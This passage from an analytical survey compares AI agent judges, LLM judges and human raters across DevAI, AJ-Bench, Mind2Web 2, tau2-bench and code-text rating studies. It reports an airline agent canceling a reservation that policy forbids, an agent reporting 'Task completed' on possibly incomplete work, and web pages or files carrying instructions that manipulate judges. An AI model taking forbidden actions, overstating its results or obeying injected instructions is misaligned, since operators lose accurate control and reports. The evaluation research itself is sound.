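However, none of the five modules runs the project. The agent judge works from the files the coding agent left and the record of what happened earlier. Some later agent judges do run projects. The one in *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, launches web projects and clicks through them before giving its verdicts.

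### What each module added

Zhuge and colleagues tested which modules were useful by adding them one at a time and measuring agreement with the consensus on the OpenHands projects.

| Modules in use | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Ask | 65.03% |
| Ask, graph | 75.95% |
| Ask, graph, read | 82.24% |
| Ask, graph, read, locate | 90.44% |
| Ask, graph, read, locate, retrieve | 90.16% |

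The first three modules added to the judge together raised agreement by 25 percentage points, and all three help it find and open the right files. The gain from each module depends partly on the order in which they were added, since locating a file is of little use to a judge that can't read it.

Retrieve raised agreement from 88.52% to 92.07% on MetaGPT and from 83.88% to 86.61% on GPT-Pilot. It made almost no difference on OpenHands, where agreement changed by only one verdict. OpenHands sometimes never ran the files it wrote, so its trajectories contained less useful information. The end of a trajectory was the most useful part. When the researchers cut off the end of GPT-Pilot's long trajectories, agreement fell to 82.51%, lower than with no trajectory at all. Cutting off the beginning did not reduce agreement.

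Adding three more modules made the judge worse. The search module picked out the three code snippets that seemed most relevant to a requirement, and agreement on OpenHands dropped from 90.44% to 86.06%. A better search method raised agreement only to 87.70%. The projects were so small that all the code usually fit into a single prompt, so search was of little use and may have added distracting material.

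Agreement fell from 90.16% to 88.52% with the planning module, which let the judge decide what to do next, and to 87.97% with the memory module, which stored earlier verdicts. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that unstable plans led the judge to collect inconsistent evidence, and that once it had passed one requirement, it too easily passed those that depended on it. These explanations are plausible, but the falls amount to only six and eight verdicts and could be due to chance.

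The best version therefore had little autonomy. It chose which files to open, but it followed the same steps for every requirement, whatever it found. You et al. would still count it as an agent judge, because it gathers and uses evidence. Their survey lists search among such a judge's tools, although the best version did not use it. The DevAI experiment supports giving a judge well-chosen evidence, but it offers no support for letting the judge plan its own investigation, at least on projects this small.

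### Agreement with the consensus

Zhuge and colleagues tested both automated judges with and without access to trajectories. The LLM judge had no modules to select the relevant parts of the material it received.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no trajectories | 84.15% | 65.30% | 60.38% |
| LLM judge, with trajectories | 68.86% | 71.85% | 70.76% |
| Agent judge, no trajectories | 88.52% | 83.88% | 90.44% |
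| Agent judge, with trajectories | 92.07% | 86.61% | 90.16% |
| Expert 38bb | 92.63% | 90.98% | 89.89% |
| Expert 231a | 92.07% | 87.43% | 89.07% |
| Expert cn9o | 83.33% | 76.23% | 78.15% |
| Average of the three experts | 89.34% | 84.88% | 85.70% |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 95.08% | 93.98% | 94.26% |

The agent judge did better than the LLM judge in all six comparisons, by 4 to 30 percentage points. The smallest gap is on MetaGPT, where the agreement rates are misleading because MetaGPT met only 22% of the requirements. A judge that marked every requirement as unmet would agree with the consensus 78% of the time. The LLM judge did not do much better than that without trajectories (84.15%) and did worse with them (68.86%). On OpenHands, marking every requirement as unmet would score 57%, compared with 60.38% for the LLM judge without trajectories.

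The published pass rates and agreement rates are enough to calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

| Cohen's kappa | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no trajectories | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| LLM judge, with trajectories | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Agent judge, no trajectories | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Agent judge, with trajectories | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The agent judge's lead is much clearer by this measure. Its kappa is at least 0.68 in every case, while the LLM judge's kappa ranges from 0.11, barely better than chance, to 0.52.

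Oddly, trajectories made the LLM judge worse on MetaGPT. With them, it passed 29% of the requirements, up from 19%, and most of the extra passes were wrong, possibly because MetaGPT often didn't save its code. A trajectory can show MetaGPT writing and running a program that is missing from the project folder, and a judge reading it may overlook that the requirement asked for a saved file. The agent judge, which looks for the file first, improved when it had the trajectories.

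The choice of judge also affects which coding agent appears best. When requirements were counted separately, the experts' consensus put GPT-Pilot slightly ahead of OpenHands and both far ahead of MetaGPT. The agent judge gave the same order with and without trajectories. The LLM judge without trajectories put MetaGPT, which the experts ranked last, in first place with 19% of requirements met, followed by GPT-Pilot with 13% and OpenHands with 11%.

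Even the agent judge was less reliable on whole tasks. A task counts as complete only if every requirement is met, so wrongly passing one requirement can make a failed task count as complete. The agent judge credited GPT-Pilot with three completed tasks, while the consensus gave it one. The LLM judge with trajectories credited OpenHands with four instead of one.

### Judge shift and disagreement

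Zhuge and colleagues also report a measure they call judge shift, which compares totals instead of individual verdicts:

judge shift = | share of requirements the judge passes − share the consensus passes |

The OpenHands results show how far judge shift and agreement can diverge. The consensus passed 42.89% of its requirements.

| Judge of OpenHands | Requirements passed | Judge shift | Agreement |
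|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no trajectories | 11.47% | 31.42 points | 60.38% |
| LLM judge, with trajectories | 43.16% | 0.27 points | 70.76% |
| Agent judge, no trajectories | 42.62% | 0.27 points | 90.44% |
| Agent judge, with trajectories | 43.44% | 0.54 points | 90.16% |

With trajectories, the LLM judge had a shift of only 0.27 points, the same as the agent judge without them. Yet about 107 of its verdicts differed from the consensus, compared with 35 for the agent judge. The LLM judge wrongly passed about 54 requirements and wrongly failed about 53, so its errors almost exactly canceled out. (These counts assume 366 requirements, which fits the published percentages better than the stated 365.)

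A small judge shift may be good enough for someone who needs only an overall score, but the errors cancelled out here by luck. On MetaGPT, the same judge with the same kind of evidence gave a pass rate 6.55 points too high. Even on OpenHands, its total was 3.56 points too high when dependencies were counted. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs the individual verdicts, and nearly three in ten of those were wrong.

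In a review, Yu confuses judge shift with the rate of disagreement, writing that in one comparison the agent judge's decisions differed from the human majority "only 0.3% of the time", against 31% for an LLM judge. Those figures are the judge shifts on OpenHands without trajectories. The agent judge actually disagreed with the consensus 9.6% of the time, still far less often than the LLM judge, which disagreed 39.6% of the time.

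### What each judge cost

| Judge | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts, including discussion | 86.5 hours of work | $1,297.50 at $15 an hour |
| Agent judge | 118 minutes | $30.58 |
| LLM judge | 11 minutes | $29.63 |

The experts' 86.5 hours come to about 10 minutes per person for each of the 165 projects. Zhuge and colleagues costed those hours at an assumed minimum wage of $15 an hour, which is too low to hire an AI expert. Median pay for computer research scientists in the United States was $67.74 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists*. At that rate, the experts would cost about $5,860, or 190 times as much as the agent judge, instead of the 42 times that the paper's figures imply.

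The lowest-paid tenth of the profession earn $38.78 an hour or less and the highest-paid tenth earn $111.60 or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. At those rates, human judging would have cost about $3,350 to $9,650 before overheads. The three coding agents produced the projects for about $630, so careful human judging would have cost roughly nine times as much as the work being judged.

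Having a panel debate every disagreement is also expensive. A single expert needed about 19 hours to judge the projects, which comes to $1,310 at the median wage. The panel's discussion alone cost about $1,930 at that wage. It overturned the majority on about 60 verdicts, so each change cost around $32, slightly more than the agent judge's entire run.

The agent judge cost only 95 cents more than the LLM judge and was much more accurate. The LLM judge had a simpler design, but it didn't select relevant material, so it had to process a lot of text, which offset the savings. The LLM judge's main advantage was that it finished in about a tenth of the time.

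These figures leave out the work of designing the agent judge and adjusting its modules. They also leave out the work of collecting the trajectories, which Zhuge and colleagues recorded with custom software and describe as nearly impossible to get in practice. But the agent judge still agreed with the consensus on 84% to 90% of requirements without trajectories, so this omission matters less. The larger omitted expense is the human consensus, which was needed to measure the agent judge's accuracy. A developer who moves to a new kind of project would have to pay for at least some expert verdicts again.

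### How closely the agent judge matches people

Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the agent judge is as reliable as their human baseline and may be more useful than an average expert working alone. Averaged over the three coding agents, the agent judge agreed with the consensus 89.6% of the time when it had access to trajectories, while individual experts agreed with the consensus 86.6% of the time.

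The expert average depends heavily on cn9o, who agreed with the consensus only 79.2% of the time. The agent judge performed about as well as the middle expert, 231a, who reached 89.5%. The top expert, 38bb, reached 91.2%. On OpenHands, the agent judge beat all three experts, but it beat the best of them by only one or two verdicts. On GPT-Pilot, it was about 16 verdicts behind 38bb.

The same three experts also produced the consensus. Each argued for their own first-round verdicts in the discussion and presumably won some of those arguments, which raised their agreement with the result. The agent judge had no such influence, so the comparison is unfair to it in this respect. The comparison with the majority vote is unfair in the same way, because that vote consists entirely of the experts' own verdicts. However, a pooled label can make a model that tends to side with the majority look better,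 as it did with GPT-4 and the MT-Bench voters.

The experts also co-wrote the paper. The conference version of *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added a check with ten outsiders, all master's or doctoral students in AI-related fields. The students judged seven OpenHands projects with 42 requirements, and their majority vote matched the consensus on 40 of them. The original experts' majority vote had matched it on 39. Zhuge and colleagues reviewed the remaining differences and decided that the consensus was right. This is good evidence that the consensus wasn't peculiar to three people, though the sample is small and the researchers were checking their own work. A more direct test of the agent judge would compare it with individuals who took no part in the consensus.

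The way the designers chose the agent judge's modules probably favors it. They kept or dropped each module based on agreement with the consensus on the OpenHands projects, then reported the judge's accuracy on those same projects. They had few versions to choose from, so the effect is probably small compared with the 20-point lead over the LLM judge, but it could easily be larger than the one or two verdicts that separate the agent judge from the best expert on OpenHands. Results for the other coding agents are only a partial check, because those agents worked on the same 55 tasks and the researchers also tried out retrieval settings on GPT-Pilot.

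The conference version also examines the agent judge's 36 errors on OpenHands. Half concerned datasets or data processing. One speech-recognition project required settings such as the learning rate to be "tuned". The agent judge saw that the program set them and passed it, but the experts thought the program had to adjust them. In another case, the researchers explain, the agent judge mistook an artificial dataset generated by OpenHands for a well-known collection of news articles. However, their table contradicts this explanation, because it shows the agent judge rejecting the dataset and the experts accepting it.

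GPT-4o powered both the agent judge and the coding agents, so the judge may have favored work produced by its own model. Tests with other models in the judge suggest that this wasn't a major problem. The judge agreed with the consensus 92.95% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 90.16% with GPT-4o. Agreement was slightly lower with two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 Coder (88.73%) and Llama 3.2 (87.76%). All four rates are closer to the experts' rates than to the LLM judge's, so the selection of evidence seems to have mattered more than the choice of model.

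All these models and the coding agents date from 2024, and no agent completed more than one of the 55 tasks. Many of the agents' failures were fairly obvious, such as a missing file or a crash. More capable agents produce larger projects with subtler faults, which a judge may miss if it reads only a few selected files. The search module might become useful on such projects, as Zhuge and colleagues expect, but the DevAI experiment can't show how accurate the judge would be on them.

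DevAI also covers only one kind of work, and its requirements often name the file to open. Zhuge and colleagues think the judge would transfer to other fields without much trouble, but agent judges don't always have such a clear lead. *Auto-Eval Judge* (2025) tested several versions of a different agent judge on BigCodeBench, a general coding benchmark, and a single-model judge matched human judgments better than most of them did.

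## Agents that change files and databases, judged with and without tools

A user asks an AI agent to read every file in a folder, collect the dates in 2024 and list them in order in a new file, `timeline.txt`. The record shows the agent opening the files, writing the list and reporting "Task completed". The agent may have missed a date even though the record looks like a success. A judge with tools can open `timeline.txt` and compare it with the original files.

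This task comes from *AJ-Bench*, released in April 2026. An agent judge confirmed that `timeline.txt` existed, read it, checked that three of the files it mentioned contained dates in 2024, and then checked the order of the entries. Even with tools, a judge has to choose the right things to check. This judge's steps could expose an invented date, but finding a missing one means going through the files that the timeline leaves out.

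### The same judge with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* contains 155 tasks and 516 labeled trajectories from agents that attempted them. In some tasks, the agents answered open-ended questions by searching the web. In others, they reorganized files, changed a Postgres database, or edited slides, documents and spreadsheets. For all but the search tasks, the researchers replayed the agents' actions to recreate the state they had produced. They then had the same model judge the work with and without tools for inspecting it.

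Of the 516 trajectories, 333 come from file, database and office tasks. Scripts labeled these, and people then reviewed the labels. These tasks don't need an agent judge in practice, but they make a good test because the right verdict is known. The labels for the broad web searches are weaker because they come from a majority vote of six models.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The "passes everything" column gives the score a judge would get by passing all work, calculated from the published error rates.

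| Task (trajectories) | Passes everything | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web searches (27) | 64 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web searches (156) | 80 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files (129) | 62 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres (100) | 64 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Slides (42) | 67 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
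| Documents (24) | 67 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets (38) | 67 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 67 | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped both models on every kind of task. The gain was largest on slides, at 31 points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for DeepSeek. A judge can learn little about how a slide turned out from a list of clicks and keystrokes, but with tools it can look at the slide. The gain was smallest on Postgres, at 2 points for GPT-5 mini and 6 for DeepSeek, probably because the commands in the record already show much of what the agent changed.

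The average gives all seven kinds of task equal weight, although slides, documents and spreadsheets make up only a fifth of the trajectories. Weighting by the number of trajectories would reduce GPT-5 mini's gain from 13.4 points to about 9.5 but raise DeepSeek's from 12.9 to 13.7.

### What the scores hide

The researchers' claim that their agent judges consistently beat the best LLM judges holds for DeepSeek with tools, but not for GPT-5 mini with tools, which scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro did without them (75.1). They didn't test Gemini 3 Pro with tools, but it would probably have improved too, since the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better with tools on all three kinds of task they tried.

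A bigger problem is that F1 rewards leniency. Because about half the trajectories in most groups are successes, a judge that passes everything would get an average F1 score of 67, higher than nine of the 13 models that judged without tools. On the deep web searches, where about two thirds of the items should pass, the same judge would score 80. Six of the 13 models scored only one or two points higher than that.

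Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here, because a judge that passes everything scores only 0.5. According to the published error rates, tools raised it from 0.61 to 0.73 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.65 to 0.75 for DeepSeek. Both models improved on all seven kinds of task. So tools did help, although both judges still made many mistakes.

Many of the mistakes DeepSeek still made with tools were failed attempts that it passed. On the file tasks, tools raised the share of successful attempts it passed from 70% to 91%, but it still passed 49% of the failed ones, compared with 50% without tools. On the Postgres tasks, it passed 57% of the failed attempts even with tools. The tools mostly helped DeepSeek recognize successful work, so it would be a poor safeguard against an agent that leaves a database in the wrong state.

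Letting DeepSeek take more turns with its tools improved its scores in every case tested. Most of the gain came from the first few extra turns, and scores on slides and documents improved more than those on other tasks. More reasoning improved scores less consistently. GPT-5 mini averaged 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek's thinking mode lowered its average by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

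Scores also depend on the model and how it uses its tools. With tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. Using ReAct, a method in which the judge writes out its reasoning before each action, GPT-5 mini's score on broad web searches dropped to 51.1, almost ten points below its score without tools. The same method raised DeepSeek's score on slides to 95.2, but there were only 42 slide trajectories, so a few verdicts can change the score substantially.

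### A judge built from small checks

These judges had to work out what to check, but in *Mind2Web 2* (2025), Gou, Huang and colleagues prepared the checks in advance. Their benchmark has 130 tasks that require long web searches, such as finding five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each task has its own agent judge, a script that breaks the task into a tree of yes-or-no checks.

For the furniture task, the script extracts each item's details and web link from the answer. A model then reads the text of the linked page, looks at a screenshot of it, and decides whether the page supports the claim. The wardrobe counts as correct only if it passes every check on it. The script combines the results from the bottom of the tree upward. Some checks are critical, which means that failing one fails the whole branch. The score s of a branch v is:

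s(v) = 0, if any critical check below it falls short of 1

s(v) = the average of the non-critical scores below it, if all critical checks pass

s(v) = 1, if all the checks below it are critical and pass

The budget is critical, so an answer that exceeds it scores 0. An answer within the budget scores 0.8 if it gets four of the five non-critical items right. Some checks also depend on earlier ones. If a task asks for a paper and its first author's email address, and the answer names the wrong paper, the judge doesn't check the address.

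The average tree has 50 nodes, 34 of which are yes-or-no checks, and the largest has 603. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first version of each script and revised it after running it. People then corrected the scripts, first by reading them and then by trying them on real answers. Creating the tasks and their judges took people at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task.

To validate the judges, one person repeated 720 of their checks, on answers to 15 tasks. This person knew the tasks well but hadn't worked on the judges, and disagreed with them on 35 checks. An experienced judge developer then went through the disagreements with this person. They found that the person had been wrong in 27 cases and the judges in seven. In the remaining case, two web pages gave different years. Four of the judges' seven errors occurred because the automatic capture had missed evidence in a collapsed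 section of a web page.

This puts the judge's accuracy at about 99%, which may be slightly too high. The review covered only the disagreements, so it couldn't reveal errors that both the judge and the person made. The developer who reviewed them also had experience building such judges, which could have influenced the close calls. But the judge and the person had agreed on 95% of the checks before the review. Checking long answers is tedious, and the person made almost four times as many known errors as the judge.

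Even a 1% error rate can matter when a task has many checks. If each of 34 checks had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the judge would get all 34 right only about 71% of the time. Errors probably cluster on a few awkward web pages, so the judge would get every check right on more tasks than that.

*AJ-Bench* took 52 of its tasks from this benchmark, and its general-purpose judges did much worse on them, with balanced accuracies of 0.68 and 0.73 when they had tools. The figures aren't directly comparable, because those judges evaluated larger parts of an answer, such as whether a film met all the conditions in the question. Still, the gap suggests that much of the accuracy in *Mind2Web 2* comes from splitting the work into small, well-defined checks. As in the DevAI experiment, the successful judge followed a fixed procedure.

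### Pairs of answers with nothing to inspect

Tools are less useful for judging ready-made pairs of answers. On such pairs, You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three models that only reason about the text. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agentic | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
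| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agentic | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Text only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | Text only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | Text only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

The agentic judges did not consistently outscore the text-only models. TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored highest on two of the benchmarks but slightly below two text-only models on JudgeBench. The other four agentic judges scored below all three text-only models on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

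The answers in these tests are complete texts, so a judge has no files or databases to inspect. Running code can help with a programming question, and a search can settle a factual one, but many of the pairs need neither. The text-only models had also been trained for this kind of comparison, which You and colleagues think helped them.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the judges differ in base model, training and design. Four of the eight sets of scores come from earlier papers, so the test conditions may also have varied. All the judges are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how much tools would help leading models, which already score above 95% on JudgeBench without them. *AJ-Bench* is better evidence of the effect of tools, because the same model judges the same work with and without them.

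### A forbidden change in the database

In one episode from the benchmark tau2-bench, a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy doesn't allow this, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway and the conversation ends politely. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports that an LLM judge passed the episode, while tau2-bench failed it because the final state of the database was wrong.

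In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers and must follow a written policy. Im ran 2,160 episodes of 90 airline and retail tasks and had GPT-4.1 mini judge each one twice. The judge saw the conversation and the log of the agent's tool calls, but not the policy or the correct result. Its verdicts were reliable, with both the same in 98.2% of episodes, but not valid, since they agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%.

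The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. It passed about 96% of all episodes, and a judge that passes nearly everything will be consistent. A judge that passed every episode without reading any would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time. The judge's Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is only about 0.07.

The benchmark's scoring isn't perfect either, so Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the episodes. They worked separately, without seeing any automated verdicts, and then resolved their disagreements. They identified 11 forbidden writes, meaning changes to the database in tasks where the agent should have changed nothing. GPT-4.1 mini marked 10 or 11 of them as passes, depending on whether it had the policy and the full conversation.

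A simple rule that makes no model calls caught all 11. It checks whether the task calls for a change to the database and whether one happened, and it passes the episode if the two answers match.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with the policy | 10 | 3 |
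| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol still approved six of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right. Giving the policy to the two weaker models hardly changed their verdicts. An LLM judge can therefore be far too lenient or far too strict, depending on the model and its prompt.

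The rule's perfect result is less impressive than it looks. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if the agent had changed the database in a task that called for no change. The rule tests for the same thing, so it could not miss any of the 11.

A fairer test uses all 53 episodes in which the two people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the data. The rule caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's own scoring caught 40. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made it incorrectly or at the wrong time. For example, the rule can't detect that an agent changed the wrong item.

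To apply the rule, someone must also specify whether the agent should change anything. The benchmark does this for each task. For live services, Im suggests doing it for each type of request. But the type of request isn't always enough. An airline allows some cancellations and forbids others, so the rule would also have to include the ticket's conditions.

None of the judges in this study had tools, and tools might not have helped with the canceled reservation. The log already showed that the agent had canceled it, and checking the database would have confirmed the cancellation but not whether the policy allowed it. The two people also found policy questions hard. Even after they agreed on a clearer definition of compliance, their separate labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.31.

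### Judging tool calls with a reference answer

A reference answer can show a judge what should have happened. *AgentJudgeBench*, released in August 2026, tests this on 3,808 tool-calling tasks. Five models planned the calls, and six LLM judges scored the plans with and without the correct sequence of calls. The researchers compared the judges' scores with a program's. None of the judges had tools of their own.

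On hard tasks without a reference, agreement with the program ranged from 69% to 85%, and it varied much more with the model that wrote the plan than with the model that judged it. Agreement averaged 71% on plans by SmolLM3 3B and 84% on those by Llama 3.3 70B, while the judges' averages ranged only from 78% to 80%. The researchers emphasize that all six judges fell between 77% and 82%, whatever their size.

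The judges' instructions partly explain this. When judges had no reference, their prompt set full marks as the default, which gave weak models too much credit. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement on SmolLM3's plans by 5.6 percentage points but changed it by at most one point for the three strongest models.

A reference answer helped some judges and hurt others. On hard tasks, it raised the agreement of QwQ 32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, from 78% to 83% on average. Across all difficulty levels, it lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hard tasks alone, GPT-5.4 gained about one point and Gemini lost less than one.

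The researchers think the two stronger judges relied too heavily on the reference and marked down plans that did the same work in a different order. They tested this by giving judges a reference from an unrelated task. For Llama 3.3 70B's plans on hard tasks, Gemini's agreement was 78.9% whether it was given the right reference or the wrong one, and 84.6% when it was given none. If Gemini had been comparing the plans with the wrong reference, its agreement should have been far lower. Having any reference at all may have made it stricter.

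### When to use an agent judge

A state check is enough when a developer can specify in advance exactly what the files or database should contain after a task. One task in *AJ-Bench* asked an agent to find a particular math paper and rename the file `answer.html`. The agent opened 51 papers and renamed none of them. The agent judge found no `answer.html` and concluded that the agent had failed, but the system somehow recorded a pass. A one-line script that checked for the file would have cost less and been more dependable than the agent judge.

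An agent judge is more useful when the evidence is in the result and the judge must interpret it, as when deciding whether a web page supports a claim. An evaluation can also use both methods, with a script to confirm that a file exists or that a database record changed, and an agent judge to assess whether the contents meet the user's request.

An agent judge needs several model calls where an LLM judge needs one, and often an environment to run its checks in. In *AJ-Bench*, each office trajectory ran on its own cloud machine. The paper calls agentic judging substantially more expensive but gives no price, and the researchers' budget limited the full test with tools to two models. Without tools, Im paid about 3 cents per verdict for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3 cents for GPT-4.1 mini. You and colleagues warn that costs and delays compound when each check depends on the last, which can make agent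 judges too slow for live use.

A judge can have the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In the file tasks, about 56% of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading what its tools returned, and 37% from faulty reasoning about correct evidence. Few came from failing to use a tool or choosing the wrong one. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found the remaining copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but it passed the work because it thought the agent's interpretation was "defensible and consistent".

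The judge may also lack the expertise to see what is wrong. In one case, an agent was supposed to fix a bug in a program for detecting objects in 3D scenes, but it made an unrelated change and left the bug in place. The judge read the whole file but spent most of its effort analyzing the agent's change and never checked the faulty line.

Evidence can get lost before it reaches the judge. Im also tried having a model check each database change before the agent made it. To save space, the system cut every message to its first 800 characters. In one retail episode, the status of a customer's order appeared at character 950, so the checker did not receive it. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, and the system ended the conversation with the change still not made.

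Tools also create security risks. A web page or file could contain instructions meant to manipulate the judge, and a judge that can change files or databases could damage the evidence it is supposed to examine. You et al. recommend restricting what judges can do with their tools. Read-only access is a sensible restriction for a judge that only needs to inspect a database.

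## Comparing a model judge with people who disagree

Programmers explain code in short texts such as code summaries, which describe what a function does, and commit messages, which record what changed and why. No state check can show whether such a text is clear or complete, so researchers have people rate it and test a model judge by how closely it matches their ratings. But the raters often disagree. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed three sets of ratings to find out how their disagreement affects the comparison.

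| | Code summaries | Commit messages | Code readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,163 | 400 | 124 |
| People rating each item | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Criteria | Content adequacy, conciseness, fluency | What changed, why it changed | Readability |
| Best judge in the original study | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4 | Mistral Large |

### What one overall figure hides

Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it works with any number of raters. The version for rating scales treats ratings of 1 and 2 as closer than ratings of 1 and 5.

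The six raters all agreed on how well some commit messages explained why the code changed, but were far apart on others. Their alpha of 0.69, which looks respectable, combines both groups of messages.

| Ratings of a message | "What": share of messages | "What": alpha | "Why": share of messages | "Why": alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High consensus (all six the same) | 8.5% | 1.00 | 21.2% | 1.00 |
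| Partial consensus (one point apart at most) | 46.5% | 0.76 | 28.8% | 0.83 |
| Low consensus (two or more points apart) | 45.0% | 0.24 | 50.0% | 0.40 |
| All messages | 100% | 0.57 | 100% | 0.69 |

Nearly half the messages had low consensus, though one unusual rating out of six is enough to put a message in that group. Three raters scored each code summary, and all three gave different scores on only 3% to 12% of the summaries. The nine readability raters agreed least, with an overall alpha of 0.23.

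Combining criteria can hide disagreement too. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts rate the answers of an AI assistant for chemists. The experts' chance-corrected agreement was 0.63 on whether an answer was complete but only 0.12 to 0.27 on the other three criteria. Pooling the ratings for all four criteria gave 0.54, higher than the average of the separate figures.

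### The matched human baseline

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe rate three code summaries from 1 to 5, and a model rates them too.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Median | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Summary 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Summary 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Researchers often start by comparing the human ratings with one another. The nine pairs of human ratings differ by an average of 1.78 points. Researchers then compare the model's ratings with the median human rating, and these differ by an average of 1.67 points. The model seems to agree with the people more closely than they agree with one another.

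This comparison is unfair because the median is less noisy than the individual ratings. On the first summary, Ana's 1 and Chloe's 5 offset each other, leaving a median of 3. We compare the model with this median but each person with another person's rating, which is harder to match.

The matched human baseline gives people the same advantage by comparing each person with the median of the others. On the second summary, Ana's 4 is 1.5 points from 2.5, the midpoint between Ben's 2 and Chloe's 3. Over all nine ratings, the average distance is 1.33 points, so people are on average closer to the rest of the group than the model is. Comparing the model with each person separately leads to the same conclusion. On average, the model is 1.89 points from a person, while two people are 1.78 points apart.

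He and colleagues make the same comparison with alpha, where higher is better:

matched gap = α(held-out person, median of the others) − α(judge, median of everyone)

A negative gap favors the judge. The baseline still puts people at a slight disadvantage, because their target is the median of one fewer rating than the judge's. It also works poorly with panels of three, because the median of the remaining two ratings is their average, which still contains much of their noise.

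On the low-consensus commit messages, GPT-4's ratings for "why" had an alpha of 0.63 with the median, compared with 0.40 among the six people. A held-out person reached 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead from 0.23 to 0.06, and the remaining lead was not statistically significant. On readability, Mistral Large reached 0.28, which was higher than the 0.23 among the people but lower than a held-out person's 0.40.

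### Choosing the items that people dispute

Selecting only the items that people dispute creates another problem, which the matched baseline doesn't remove. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 80% of the time. They will disagree on 32% of the questions. If a researcher examines only those questions, the two people never agree, by definition. A third person of equal skill must side with one of them each time, and so agrees with each half the time on average. The third person looks better than the other two only because the researcher used the first two people's answers to choose the questions.

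Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond correlation* that random labels in a simulation appeared to agree with people better as the share of disputed items grew. They found the same pattern with real judges. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the human majority, measured by alpha, was 0.72, about the same as the 0.70 among people. On the most disputed items, its alpha was 0.37, compared with 0.04 among people, but on items where all the people agreed, it reached only 0.83.

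He and colleagues checked for this effect using human raters. In one control, they had one rater act as the judge and used the remaining raters to determine which items were disputed. They tried this on the content adequacy of code summaries, where GPT-4-turbo had a large lead of 0.43 on low-consensus items even after matching. The human "judge" had a lead of 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python ones. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries, against the same raters, was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Its lead is therefore not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than a person would.

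Commit messages had six raters, so the researchers could use three to determine which messages were disputed and the other three for the comparison. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three. GPT-4's lead on "why" shrank to 0.03. It kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when they compared it with individual raters. In another check, people led by 0.04, which was within the margin of error. On these messages, GPT-4 and a typical rater seem about equally good at matching the group.

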